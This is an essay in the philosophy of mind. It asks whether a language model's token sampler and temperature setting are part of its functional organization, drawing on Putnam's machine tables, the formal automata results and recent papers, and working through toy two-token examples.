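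No computer could store such a table. Instead, the program uses the network's weights to compute the row for any context when it needs it. Nearly all the contexts are gibberish that no one will ever type, but they still belong in the table because a Description has to be true of what the system would do as well as what it does.

On the seeded description, the total number of states is the number of contexts times the number of generator states. A generator with a 64-bit state has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible states, which would raise GPT-3's total from about $10^{9628}$ to about $10^{9647}$.

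### What do the formal results assume about decoding?

Several theorems identify language models with known types of automata, but under different assumptions about how the model chooses tokens. Viriyasuthee proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which has a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

One half of the proof constructs a finite-state machine that imitates a given language model. The machine has a state for each context. When the model generates a token, the machine moves to the state for the new context without reading any input. When a token comes from outside, the machine reads it and moves to the corresponding state.

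The other half shows that a language model with a window of two tokens can imitate any finite-state machine. The vocabulary consists of names for the machine's states and inputs. For example, to imitate the changes of state in Block's vending machine, the model would receive the context "state 1, nickel" and write "state 2". The name of the next coin would follow "state 2", and the model would write the next state.

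Viriyasuthee assumes that the model's output is deterministic, as it is at temperature zero, and formally defines a language model as a function from a context to one next token. This definition already includes a sampler, but only a greedy one. The argument would also cover a sampled run if the machine's state included the generator's state, as in the eight-state table. The next token would again be a function of the state, and the number of states would still be finite.

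Zekri and colleagues keep the probabilities and show that any such model is equivalent to a Markov chain, a process whose current state determines the probabilities of its next state. A Markov chain has no inputs, so the prompt only sets the starting state. This matches the probabilistic description of a model generating text without interruption.

They also prove that the chain has a unique stationary distribution, so if the model writes for long enough, the share of time it spends in each state no longer depends on the prompt. In the toy model, the share for A is 7/11, or about 0.636, and the chain converges quickly. After two steps, the probability of being in A is 0.64 if the model started in A and 0.63 if it started in B.

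This theorem depends on softmax, which gives every token some chance at any positive temperature. Greedy decoding removes that guarantee. For example, a two-token network that favors *a* after *a* and *b* after *b* would repeat the last token of its prompt forever. Low temperatures come close to this. The 14-state network needed about 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but at 0.2 it had not converged after a million steps.

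Svete and Cotterell (2023), in *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, study recurrent networks, an older type of network that condenses the text so far into a hidden state of fixed size and updates that state after every token. They simplify the network so that each of its $D$ units is either 0 or 1, which gives at most $2^D$ hidden states. These simplified networks can represent exactly the same probability distributions over texts as deterministic probabilistic finite-state automata. "Deterministic" here means that the current state and the emitted token fix the next state. The token is still chosen at random, as in the toy model's table.

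Svete and Cotterell's theorem does not include a sampler. They define a language model as a probability distribution over strings of symbols, and they count two models as equivalent if every string has the same probability under both. This is weaker than having the same machine table, since two machines with different states can produce the same probabilities. Svete and Cotterell distinguish it from strong equivalence, which requires a one-to-one correspondence between the steps the two models take to produce a string.

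### Models that write down their reasoning

*On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to models that write intermediate steps before or between the parts of their answer. The steps go back into the network as context, and a simple program deletes them from the final text. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the full texts that become that answer once the steps are deleted.

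By writing out steps, a model can imitate machines in which a token does not determine the next state, such as the faulty machine with two independent draws. Each token the model emits names a letter and a next state. In state A, it would emit "*a*, now in A" with probability 0.36, "*a*, now in B" with 0.24, "*b*, now in A" with 0.24 and "*b*, now in B" with 0.16. After the program deletes the state names, the remaining text has the same statistics as the faulty machine's output. Some machines of this type have no deterministic equivalent, so writing down the state expands what a simple recurrent network can represent.

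With unlimited numerical precision, the increase is much larger. Nowak and colleagues prove that both recurrent networks and transformers, the networks behind current chatbots, can then represent the same distributions over strings as probabilistic Turing machines, which are Turing machines that choose some steps at random. The network writes down each change to the Turing machine's tape and state, then uses this record to work out the current tape and state at later steps. They acknowledge that unlimited precision is unrealistic because real networks use numbers of fixed size. A real model with a finite context window therefore remains a finite automaton, whether or not it writes down its reasoning.

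Like Svete and Cotterell, Nowak and colleagues define a language model as a distribution over strings, but their constructions depend on sampling. In the recurrent case, the network imitates a machine that makes random choices. It makes each choice by sampling a token that records the machine's next state, and it reads that token at the following step. Under greedy decoding, the network would make the same choice every time.

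### Does the definition of a language model include a sampler?

Simmons puts the sampler into the definition. On this account, a language model is a conditional probability distribution paired with a sampling function, which takes the distribution and a number between 0 and 1 and returns a token:

$$w_i = \text{Sample}\big(P(\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),\, r_i\big)$$

Here $w_i$ is the new token and $r_i$ is the random number for that step. The sampling function is deterministic because the random number is a separate argument. Simmons treats $r_i$ as a variable from outside the model that the user cannot set. The sampler is inside the system, as in the probabilistic and seeded descriptions, but unlike in those, the random number is an input.

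A definition can also depend on the sampler when it treats the model's output as a distribution. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) defines a large language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over complete outputs. A single call returns one sample from this distribution. The distribution depends on how the system selects each token, so a different sampler would generally give a different function.

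Simmons gives an example where these definitions disagree. A user asks a model to flip a coin, and the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. With greedy decoding, the model always answers "Heads". With top-2 sampling, it answers "Heads" 51 percent of the time. Simmons compared both with a fair coin using total variation distance, which here is the difference between the frequency of heads and one half. The distance was 0.5 for greedy decoding and about 0.01 for top-2 sampling. The two decoding methods give two different language models under Simmons's definition and two different functions under Gross's. They give the same language model if a language model is only the distribution its network computes.

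## Is picking a token part of the system or something done to it?

Putnam's definitions allow a chosen token to be either an input to the system, as in the network description, or something the system produces, as in the other two descriptions. A functionalist looking for a mind in a chatbot therefore needs a further reason to include the sampler in the system or exclude it. Most of the reasons philosophers and programmers have given apply to any sampler, whether greedy or random.

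### The case for leaving the sampler out

In *LLMs are weirder than you think*, a post for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Shiller argues that the sampler is not part of whatever mind a chatbot may have. Developers train the network at enormous expense, while the sampler is a short handwritten script with no trained parameters. A programmer can change it halfway through a text without altering the network's weights. Shiller concludes that the sampler "utilizes but doesn't constitute" any such mind.

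The same network could also run with strange samplers. One of Shiller's examples always takes the third most probable word. Another adds up the digits in each word's probability and picks the word with the highest sum. A third shows the leading candidates to a focus group and lets it choose. For a given context, the network does the same computation in every case. Shiller therefore thinks the choice of sampler has more to do with what people want from the text than with the model.

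*Where is it like to be a language model?* (Sloan, 2026) draws the line in the same place. Sloan, a novelist and programmer, writes a text generator in about fifteen lines of code. One line runs a forward pass, a single run of the network that turns the context into probabilities. The other lines, including the sampler and the loop around it, are an ordinary program. Sloan identifies the model with the forward pass because nobody can fully explain that part. But this makes the boundary depend on what people currently understand. If researchers worked out exactly how a network computes its probabilities, that would be no reason to move the computation outside the mind.

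Sloan also argues that a single forward pass is useful by itself, because people would still consult language models that could only give one-token answers. Something would have to pick that token, but a person can also use a network without a sampler by reading its probabilities. In one experiment, Sloan asked models to report, with a single letter, whether their experience was positive or negative. For models with downloadable weights, Sloan read the probabilities of the two letters directly. For commercial models, Sloan sent about 1,000 queries to each and counted the answers.

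Shiller points out that the sampler is simple, untrained and replaceable. Parts of the network are also simple and untrained. Softmax, for example, has no trained parameters. In a mixture-of-experts network, a trained component scores many sub-networks for each token, and a hand-written rule activates the few with the highest scores. This is the same operation as the first step of top-k sampling, but it happens in the middle of the network. Living things also have simple, unlearned parts, such as a newborn's sucking reflex, which is part of how hunger leads to feeding.

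Being replaceable is an odd reason for a functionalist to exclude the sampler from the system, since functionalism implies that any part can be replaced by another that does the same job. Replacing the sampler with one that does a different job, such as always taking the third most probable word, would change almost the whole text. The network can also be replaced partway through a conversation. Shiller mentions that a company might update its model during a conversation that lasts for weeks, or use different models for different parts of it.

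The focus group is a better example for Shiller's side. Its members would bring their own knowledge of language, so the text would reflect judgments that didn't come from the network. It seems natural to say that they are doing something to the model's output. A greedy sampler adds no judgment, because the network's scores already determine what it picks, and a random sampler adds chance but no knowledge. So even if the focus group is outside the system, that doesn't show that ordinary samplers are.

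### A network that nearly always predicts a dummy word

Shiller also imagines a network trained to give nearly all its probability to two dummy words. If the current word is a noun, the network gives "foo" 75 percent and "bar" 24 percent. Otherwise it swaps the two percentages. It divides the remaining 1 percent among the words that would be likely in ordinary text. The sampler throws out every "foo" and "bar", so the text might be almost identical to a normal model's.

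The two-token model can be changed in this way. Count *a* as a noun and *b* as some other kind of word, and divide the last 1 percent in the original proportions:

| Next token | Probability after *a* | Probability after *b* |
|---|---|---|
| foo | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| bar | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| *a* | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| *b* | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The sampler discards "foo" and "bar" and rescales the remaining probabilities. After *a*, the probability of *a* is 0.006 divided by 0.010, or 0.60, as in the original model. After *b* it is 0.70. Without the filter, a greedy sampler using the same network would never write a real word, and a sampler that drew from the full list would write 100 dummy words in a row 37 percent of the time.

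Shiller sees no reason to deny that this network has the kinds of cognition a normal one has. Most of its computation would go into sorting the real words, since predicting "foo" and "bar" is trivial. The example shows that a high probability need not reflect what most of the network's computation is for.

But the example is a problem for anyone who draws the boundary around the network. If the network is the whole system, its output is the list of probabilities, and the altered network never produces the same list as the original. By Block and Fodor's strict standard, the two networks then have no states in common. If the system also includes the filter and sampler, the original and altered systems have exactly the same machine table. Someone who draws the boundary around the network could count only the relative probabilities of the real words as output, but the obvious reason to ignore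 the dummy words is that the sampler discards them.

A programmer could also move the filter into the network, whose last step can add a constant to each token's logit. Subtracting 20 from the logits of "foo" and "bar" would divide their softmax weights by about 485 million, so an ordinary sampler would almost never pick them. The text would have practically the same statistics as before. If moving the filter from the sampler to the network moves it into the mind, the mind's boundary depends on how a programmer arranged the code.

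### What carries over from one step to the next

The final probabilities can affect later steps only through the token that the sampler picks, because the next step receives the context with that token added but not the probabilities themselves. This is a reason to count the sampler as part of the system.

The earlier run in which the two-token model wrote *a b a b* illustrates this. At the first step, the random number 0.35 selected *a*. If someone had raised the probability of *a* at that step from 0.60 to 0.90, the same number would still have selected *a*, and the rest of the run would have been the same. Making that change at the second step instead would have changed the text to *a a b b*. The second number, 0.72, originally selected *b*, but with the cut at 0.90 it would have selected *a*. The next number, 0.65, would then have come after *a* instead of *b*, so it would have selected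 *b*, and 0.91 would have selected *b* again.

Shiller points out that the network processes the user's words in the same way as the words it helped to write. It could compute a prediction after each of the user's words, but when no token will be selected, the software can skip the final conversion into probabilities because later steps don't need it.

A real transformer passes both the token and a key-value cache from one step to the next. As the network processes a token, each layer computes two vectors for it, called a key and a value, and the cache stores them. When a later token arrives, each layer compares it with the earlier keys to find the relevant parts of the context, then takes in information from the matching values. The stored vectors contain intermediate results of the computation that led to each list of probabilities, and those results reach later steps without going through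 the sampler.

Sloan considers the cache an ordinary piece of software, because a model without one gives exactly the same response more slowly. The program can recompute everything in the cache from the context and the weights. This shows that storing the keys and values is optional, but the program still has to compute them, and later steps use them in the same way whether they were stored or recomputed.

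*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that they do. The experimenters put an unlikely word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model answers that the word was an accident. When the experimenters also added a representation of the word to the model's internal activity before the word appeared, Claude Opus 4.1 apologized for the word less often across 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words. The tokens were the same either way, so the difference must have come through the intermediate results.

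Some information about the network's earlier predictions also survives, although the full list of probabilities does not. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is zero when one token has all the probability and increases as the probabilities become more even. Five large chatbot models each responded to the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of responses. Every model had lower entropy on its own responses than on any other model's. Asvin G. and Lindsey trace part of this difference to an internal representation of how unlikely the latest token was according to the network's earlier predictions.

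This doesn't show that the network detects the sampler, because the models in the comparison were reading finished text. A person who pasted in the same words would give the network the same input.

The sampler is therefore one of two links between steps, but it is the only one that adds new tokens to the context while the model is writing. Its choices can have lasting effects. Shiller mentions that a sampler could favor French words. After a few sentences the context would be in French, and the network would probably continue in French even if the sampler stopped favoring them.

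The lasting effects of sampled tokens are not enough to make the sampler part of the system, because the user's words also have lasting effects and nobody counts the user as part of the model. A better reason to include the sampler is that an ordinary one chooses tokens using only the network's probabilities and a random number, whereas the user's words come from someone else's mind.

### Does a mind need something that acts?

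In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that nearly every theory explains belief and desire by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think that questions about representation apply first to the language model, while questions about action apply first to the chatbot, which developers create by sampling from the model.

Their main example of representation needs no sampler. Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. This information is present in the network whether or not a sampler then picks a move.

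Action is different because a network alone produces only numbers. In an AI agent like Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service program, those numbers affect the outside world only through the text the sampler has chosen. Action matters to whether a system has beliefs and desires. On the interpretationist view, a system has them if they best explain sufficiently complex behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

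Shiller compares pretraining to estimating how many students will choose each option on a multiple-choice exam. Someone doing this needs to know the right answers and the likely mistakes, but never has to answer a question. Aboulalaâ also separates prediction from choice, using decision theory, in which a choice requires both probabilities and a measure of how bad each kind of error would be. Choosing the most probable output is the right rule if all outputs that aren't an exact match are equally bad. Minimum Bayes risk decoding can use a measure that gives credit for near misses, so it may choose a different output from the same probabilities.

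Some of a chatbot's apparent goals may come from its training rather than its sampler. Training can make helpful answers more probable, and an ordinary sampler will then usually produce them. Such goals would be in the weights, but the model would still need a rule for choosing tokens to turn them into behavior.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers avoids the question of whether chatbots have real beliefs by introducing "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted as that of a system that believes it. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) notes that interpretationists define ordinary belief this way, while Chalmers only stipulates what the new word means. Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the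 hardware. The model's side of that thread consists of chosen tokens, so the network could not produce it without some way of selecting them.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) take a similar view of the characters that chatbots play. They argue that a character can have a mind if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the most efficient way to predict the conversation. They contrast such characters with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. People could not settle a disagreement about what Wilson was thinking, but they can check their predictions about a chatbot character against what it writes. Keeling and Street attribute the mind to the character in the conversation, not to the network, and hold that several different networks could take turns producing that character.

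All of these theories require something to select the tokens, but they don't all make the selector part of the mind. People need vocal cords to speak, but few would say that a person's beliefs are partly in their vocal cords. An interpretationist could likewise treat the sampler as necessary for producing text but not as part of the mind.

One could also object that a network without a sampler still has dispositions. A completely paralyzed person can't act but still has beliefs and desires, and would act if the connection to the muscles were restored. Perhaps a network is similarly disposed to write certain words if someone connects a sampler. But while the person's brain has a normal way to control the muscles, the words the network would write depend on which sampler is connected. It would write one text with an ordinary sampler and another with a sampler that always took the third most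 probable word. To say what the network is disposed to write, one has to say which sampler is the normal one.

### What training adds

Training could make one sampler the normal one. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in an existing text, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The text supplies every token, so there is nothing for a sampler to select.

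Reinforcement learning does need a sampler, because the sampler determines which responses get scored. The system writes complete responses, and people or a program score them. Training then raises the probabilities of the tokens in good responses and lowers those in bad ones.

In the two-token model, a single draw can determine which token training makes more likely. After *a*, the logits are 0.405 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Suppose either token earns a reward of one point when drawn, and training changes the two logits directly. A simple learning rule raises the drawn token's logit by one minus its probability and lowers the other token's logit by that other token's probability. If the sampler drew *a*, the logits become 0.805 and −0.4, and the probability of *a* rises from 0.60 to 0.77. If it drew *b*, they become −0.195 and 0.6, and the probability of *a* falls to 0.31. A greedy sampler would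 always draw *a*, so training would never reinforce *b*, even though *b* would earn the same reward.

The sampler can therefore help shape the weights, but a cause of something need not be part of it. Teachers change their students' brains without becoming parts of their students' minds. Putnam's machine table describes what a system would do now, so two systems with the same table have the same organization even if they came about in different ways.

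The argument from training is more relevant to teleosemantic theories, on which an internal state represents something partly because a process of selection gave it that function. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training a language model can count as such a process. In reinforcement learning, the network's behavior succeeds or fails with tokens drawn in a particular way. This is a reason to treat that way of drawing tokens as the normal one for the network, but not a reason to treat every sampler a user might later choose as normal.

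Even so, a network can come to treat its own text differently without reinforcement learning. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-weight model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The pretrained version had about the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text. A gap appeared after the next stage, which trains the network on example responses, but only when the text was in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on pairs of better and worse responses extended the gap to text outside the assistant's part, and reinforcement learning widened it further. The first two methods do not require the network to train on its own fresh output. Selecting the training responses for quality, or training only on the assistant's words, may have been enough to start the effect.

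### Noise between a decision and a movement

People have something like a sampler too. Someone who decides to throw a dart at the same spot twice will rarely hit it twice, partly because nerves and muscles don't respond exactly the same each time. Block describes two ways to draw a person's boundary. Noise in the muscles is outside the system if we count nerve impulses as the system's outputs, and inside if we count bodily movements.

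Noise in a decision is a closer match for sampling than the motor noise in a dart throw. Motor noise usually affects how well people carry out a decision they have already made, while a sampler can change "yes" to "no". In the two-token model, nothing selects *a* or *b* before the draw. People who face the same choice twice don't always choose the same option. Psychologists often describe such choices with the softmax formula, including its temperature, and treat the variation as part of how the person decides.

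Which of these comparisons fits may change from one token to the next. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own chat responses, Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median entropy of 0.02 nats. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003 would give about the same value. At a step like this, the network gives one token nearly all the probability, and the draw can only cause an occasional slip. On ordinary web text, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to a choice among almost six equally likely tokens. When a chatbot's next token is that uncertain, the draw determines what it writes.

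Noise in a human decision arises at least partly in the same neurons that weigh the options, whereas a chatbot's sampler is a separate piece of code that engineers can remove. This difference matters to someone who identifies the mind with a particular physical thing, but it matters less on Putnam's account, because a machine table gives only the probability of each transition, not which part of the machine produces it.

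### Is sampling the same as choosing?

The title of Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, suggests an argument about the sampler, but the argument is mainly about moral responsibility. It has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to its actions.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality, which means that its thoughts are about things for the agent itself and not just for an outside interpreter. It also needs to be able to regard its actions as its own.
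3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems based on transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard actions as their own.

Keshet concludes that these systems can't be morally responsible for what they write. Only the fourth premise concerns language models, and only part of the support for it concerns the sampler. Keshet says a model may give different answers to the same prompt because of random selection, not because the system deliberates, weighs alternatives or commits itself to a result. On this view, free will requires that an action belong to the agent, and unpredictability does nothing to ensure that.

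This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that randomness gives a chatbot free will. It does little to support the fourth premise, because Keshet would also deny agency to a model that used greedy decoding, which Keshet lists among the sampling strategies. The rest of the support comes from the claims that networks learn only statistical patterns, that their symbols connect to the world only through people's interpretations, and that they have no point of view from which to endorse what they produce. These claims are about the network or the whole system, and changing the sampler would not affect them.

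Keshet also supports the premise by saying that sampling happens only after training. That is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning. The mistake matters because Keshet cites the training process as evidence that a model never learns from text it has produced.

Any weighing of alternatives may also happen before the draw, as the network computes its probabilities, or over many draws, as a model writes out its reasoning. Keshet considers models that reason in writing and argues that each step still follows statistical patterns and that the model doesn't recognize reasons as reasons. If that argument succeeds, it is because of what the model's states lack. Using a random number at each step would not be enough to support it, since people's decisions may also involve some randomness.

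Keshet argues against functionalism that two systems can have the same inputs and outputs without both having states that mean something to them. Putnam could accept this, because his theory also requires the right internal states and transitions. Keshet adds that even the right functional organization would not be enough without intrinsic meaning and authorship. Functionalists deny this, so the disagreement is about functionalism in general.

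None of this places the sampler outside the system. Keshet treats the network and the sampler as one system and denies that the system as a whole is an agent. Someone can agree that a random draw is not a choice and still include the draw in the machine table. The worn spring in the vending machine doesn't choose to keep a customer's nickel, but the machine's table has to include the chance that the nickel will be kept.

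## Does temperature belong to the functional organization?

Under Putnam's definitions, temperature belongs to the functional organization in the probabilistic description, which includes the sampler. The entries in that description's machine table are the token probabilities after the sampler has divided the logits by the temperature. Changing the temperature therefore changes every row of the table, except a row in which all the tokens are equally likely. Block and Fodor argue that one changed entry makes every state different, so by their argument the two temperature settings have no states in common.

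The other two descriptions give different answers. In the network description, the output is the network's own list of probabilities, so the sampler's temperature has no place in the table and nothing changes. In the seeded description, temperature moves the cut between the tokens, which affects only the generator states whose numbers lie between the old cut and the new one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 in the eight-state table changes a single entry, because 0.65 now selects *b* after *b* instead of *a*. Raising it to 1.1 changes nothing. The cuts move from 0.60 to 0.59 and from 0.70 to 0.68, and none of the four random numbers lies in either gap. (A realistic generator can return so many numbers that some would fall even in gaps this small.)

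A Description can also include the temperature control. The two-token model then has four states instead of two: A and B at temperature 1, and A and B at temperature 2. Turning the control is an input that moves the system from one pair of states to the other, as a nickel moves Block's vending machine from state 1 to state 2. One table covers both temperatures, so a new setting changes the system's state but not its functional organization. But this Description is true only of a system whose control someone can turn.

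### Do small changes matter?

Someone who finds the strict answer absurd may reply that a small change in temperature makes a nearly identical machine. In the two-token model, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.1 changes no probability by more than 0.02. If the true temperature is 1, each token multiplies the odds in favor of the correct table over the table for 1.1 by an average factor of only about 1.0003. An observer who knew both tables would therefore need about 9,000 tokens to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which one had produced the text. Telling a temperature of 1 from 2 would take about 290 tokens.

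Temperatures of 1 and 1.1 therefore match over a short conversation, but not over a long enough one. Any fixed margin also runs into the earlier problem that small steps add up. Fifteen increases of 10 percent raise a temperature of 0.5 to about 2.1.

With a real model, it is also unclear what to compare. Kong and Lin (2026), in *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 245 simulated social interactions in which characters pursue goals. The average goal-completion score was between 0.75 and 0.78 at temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, and fell to 0.70 at 1.5. Moving between mid-range temperatures barely changed the average but reversed 16 to 17 percent of the individual outcomes. Some of these outcomes would probably have reversed even at a fixed temperature, because each run uses different draws. A comparison of probabilistic tables should ignore those reversals,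 since the tables contain probabilities and not particular draws.

A higher temperature doesn't always make a whole text less predictable. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives an example with two steps and the tokens 0 and 1. The first token is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 0.51, but after a 0 it is 0 with probability 0.99. Lowering the temperature makes the first token more likely to be 1, and the second token is harder to guess after a 1. The two-token text has an entropy of about 1.55 bits at temperature 0.1 and about 1.52 bits at 0.5, where one bit is the entropy of a fair coin toss. The effect is small here, but it shows that the gap between two temperature settings is a poor measure of how different the texts will be.

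Another way to match tables is by a property that temperature leaves unchanged. In the two-token model, the logit of *a* exceeds that of *b* by 0.405 after *a* and by 0.847 after *b*. Temperature divides both gaps by the same number, so the second gap is always about 2.1 times the first. Two tables could count as the same whenever raising every probability in one to the same positive power, then rescaling each row to sum to 1, gives the other. This rule allows chains of small steps, because if each table matches the next, the first also matches the last. For example, if squaring takes the first table to the second and cubing takes the second to the third, the sixth power takes the first to the third.

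A drawback of the rule is that it groups all positive temperatures together. At temperature 100, the two-token model picks *a* with probability 0.501 after *a* and 0.502 after *b*, which is almost the same as tossing a coin. A real model at that setting would write gibberish. If having a mind requires behavior that beliefs and desires can explain, a functionalist could not treat the gibberish and an ordinary conversation as products of the same psychological organization. The settings share the network's contribution, but the description of the network already covers that.

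### Moving the temperature into the weights

Temperature looks separate from the network because a user can change it without touching the weights. But a programmer can get the same result by editing the weights. Let $h$ be the network's final vector for the context, $w_i$ the vector it holds for token $i$, and $b_i$ the small constant that some networks add. The logit is

$$z_i = h \cdot w_i + b_i.$$

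Now divide every $w_i$ and $b_i$ by $T$ and leave the rest of the network alone. The new logits are

$$z_i' = h \cdot \frac{w_i}{T} + \frac{b_i}{T} = \frac{z_i}{T},$$

and softmax at temperature 1 gives

$$\frac{e^{z_i'}}{\sum_j e^{z_j'}} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = p_i(T).$$

In every context, the edited network at temperature 1 gives the same probabilities as the original at temperature $T$. In the two-token model, halving the output weights reduces the logits for *a* from 0.405 and 0.847 to about 0.20 and 0.42. The probabilities of *a* become 0.55 and 0.60, the same as in the original network at temperature 2.

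Two practical details complicate this but don't affect the principle. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes how some networks use the same token vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Dividing those vectors by $T$ would also change how the network processes its context, so the programmer would have to make a separate copy for the output. Rounding would also make the two sets of probabilities differ in the last few digits for most values of $T$.

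The edit makes the network description and the probabilistic description disagree about which systems are the same:

| Pair of systems | Network description | Probabilistic description |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights at temperature 1, and original weights at temperature 2 | Same table | Different tables |
| Original weights at temperature 2, and halved output weights at temperature 1 | Different tables | Same table |

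On the probabilistic description, then, neither the temperature nor the scale of the output weights is a separate part of the functional organization. Only their combined effect appears in the table. Setting the temperature to 2 and using smaller output weights can produce the same probabilities, just as gears and a circuit can be used to build the same vending machine.

The edit doesn't change the output of greedy decoding, because dividing all the logits by a positive number preserves their order. Mattei and Loureiro prove a converse. If replacing the logits with a fixed linear mixture of them never changes the top token, for any possible logits, then the replacement is equivalent to a change of temperature, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

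Some sampler settings can't be built exactly into the output weights. Temperature zero would require dividing by zero, and softmax with finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Dividing the output weights by 0.01 comes close, since it lowers the probability of *b* after *a* to about 2.5 in a billion billion.

Top-p presents a different obstacle because the tokens it removes depend on the context. At a threshold of 0.65, for instance, the two-token model loses *b* after *b* but not after *a*. Rescaling the output weights cannot do that. A programmer could still build the cut-off into the model by adding a step that sorts the probabilities, but that step would be a new operation, not just a change to some numbers.

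### Networks that set their own temperature

*The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoDeco, a system that lets a language model set its own temperature and top-p. It adds two small networks, called heads, to a trained model. At each step, the first head computes a temperature from the model's final vector, and the second computes a top-p threshold from that vector and the new temperature. The model then uses both values to adjust its probabilities, and a token is drawn as usual.

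Nobody knows the right temperature for each token, so Wang and colleagues couldn't train the heads on correct answers. Instead, they kept the original weights fixed and adjusted the heads to make the actual next token more probable in solutions to mathematics problems. Ordinary top-p gets in the way of this method, because training works by following small changes in the result, while a hard cut-off makes probabilities jump to zero. During training they therefore used a soft cut-off, which multiplies a token's probability by

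$$e^{-\alpha(c-P)}$$

when the running total $c$, up to and including that token, exceeds the threshold $P$. With $\alpha$ at 30, the value in their illustration, and a threshold of 0.65, the two-token model would keep a chance of about 1 in 19,000 of picking *b* after *b*.

Wang and colleagues tested AutoDeco on four models and eight benchmarks. With AutoDeco, Llama-Nemotron-8B averaged 46.1 percent on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 42.6 percent with ordinary sampling (temperature and top-p both at 1) and 42.5 percent with greedy decoding. For a larger Qwen model, the gain over ordinary sampling was only half a point. They also used the test questions themselves to find the best fixed settings, which no real user could do, and AutoDeco scored within a point of those settings. The best fixed settings varied widely by task. Llama-Nemotron-8B did best at temperature 0.8 on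 one mathematics set and at 0.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

The heads sometimes also responded to requests about style. After further training to make this reliable, asking for low diversity reduced the average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61, and the change was in the right direction for 99 of 100 questions. The control was still imprecise, since even demanding no randomness at all lowered the temperature only modestly.

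Shiller's reasons for excluding the sampler apply poorly to these settings. In AutoDeco, training determines how the temperature responds to the context, and the model itself computes the temperature. The draw is still a separate, untrained procedure, so one could count the temperature as part of the network and leave the draw outside.

A temperature that varies with the context can also produce probabilities that no single setting can. Suppose a head chose 0.5 after *a* and 2 after *b*. The probability of *a* would be 0.69 after *a* and 0.60 after *b*, whereas at every fixed positive temperature *a* is more likely after *b*. Under the rule that matches tables by a single power, this would therefore be a different machine.

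Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, go further by training the temperature and the language model together with reinforcement learning. At each step, a small head outputs the probability of changing the temperature. A random draw determines whether it changes, and if it does, a second draw sets the new value. On six mathematics benchmarks, their method beat the best fixed or adaptive alternative by about one percentage point on average for both models in the main comparison. The system tended to use higher temperatures during uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic and final answers.

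This design changes the machine's states as well as its probabilities. In an ordinary language model, the context fixes the probabilities of everything that happens next. Here, the last temperature also matters because the system may keep it, so the table needs a state for each combination of context and previous temperature. The text doesn't reveal the previous temperature, so someone who knew the starting state and saw every token could no longer be sure which state the system was in.

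The boundary between the network and its settings varies from system to system. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (2026) describes a method that learns which temperatures to use while a model is in training, so the temperature influences the weights. Kong and Lin compute one temperature per prompt from activity halfway through the network, but the calculation relies on values they chose by hand, such as 0.30 for rigorous conversations and 1.50 for playful ones.

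### Services that fix the temperature

Companies have also taken the control away from users. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested 205 models and found 33 that offered no control over temperature. Of these, 27 were OpenAI models, all of which rejected requests that specified a temperature. Five were Anthropic models, which either rejected the setting or ignored it, and one was a Google model, which ignored it. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message stating that the model supports only the default temperature of 1.

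According to Braintrust's documentation, GPT-5.1 and later models accept a temperature if the user turns reasoning off, so the restriction is slightly less strict than it appears from Dai and Fan's count.

Locking the temperature control makes little difference to most of the machine tables. If the worn spring in the vending machine has an adjusting screw and the owner seals the panel over it, the machine still keeps the same share of nickels. Only the description that treats the setting as an input has to change, because users can no longer supply that input. But a lock does help identify the normal sampler. When every user of a model gets the same temperature, we can describe what the model is disposed to write without choosing among settings.

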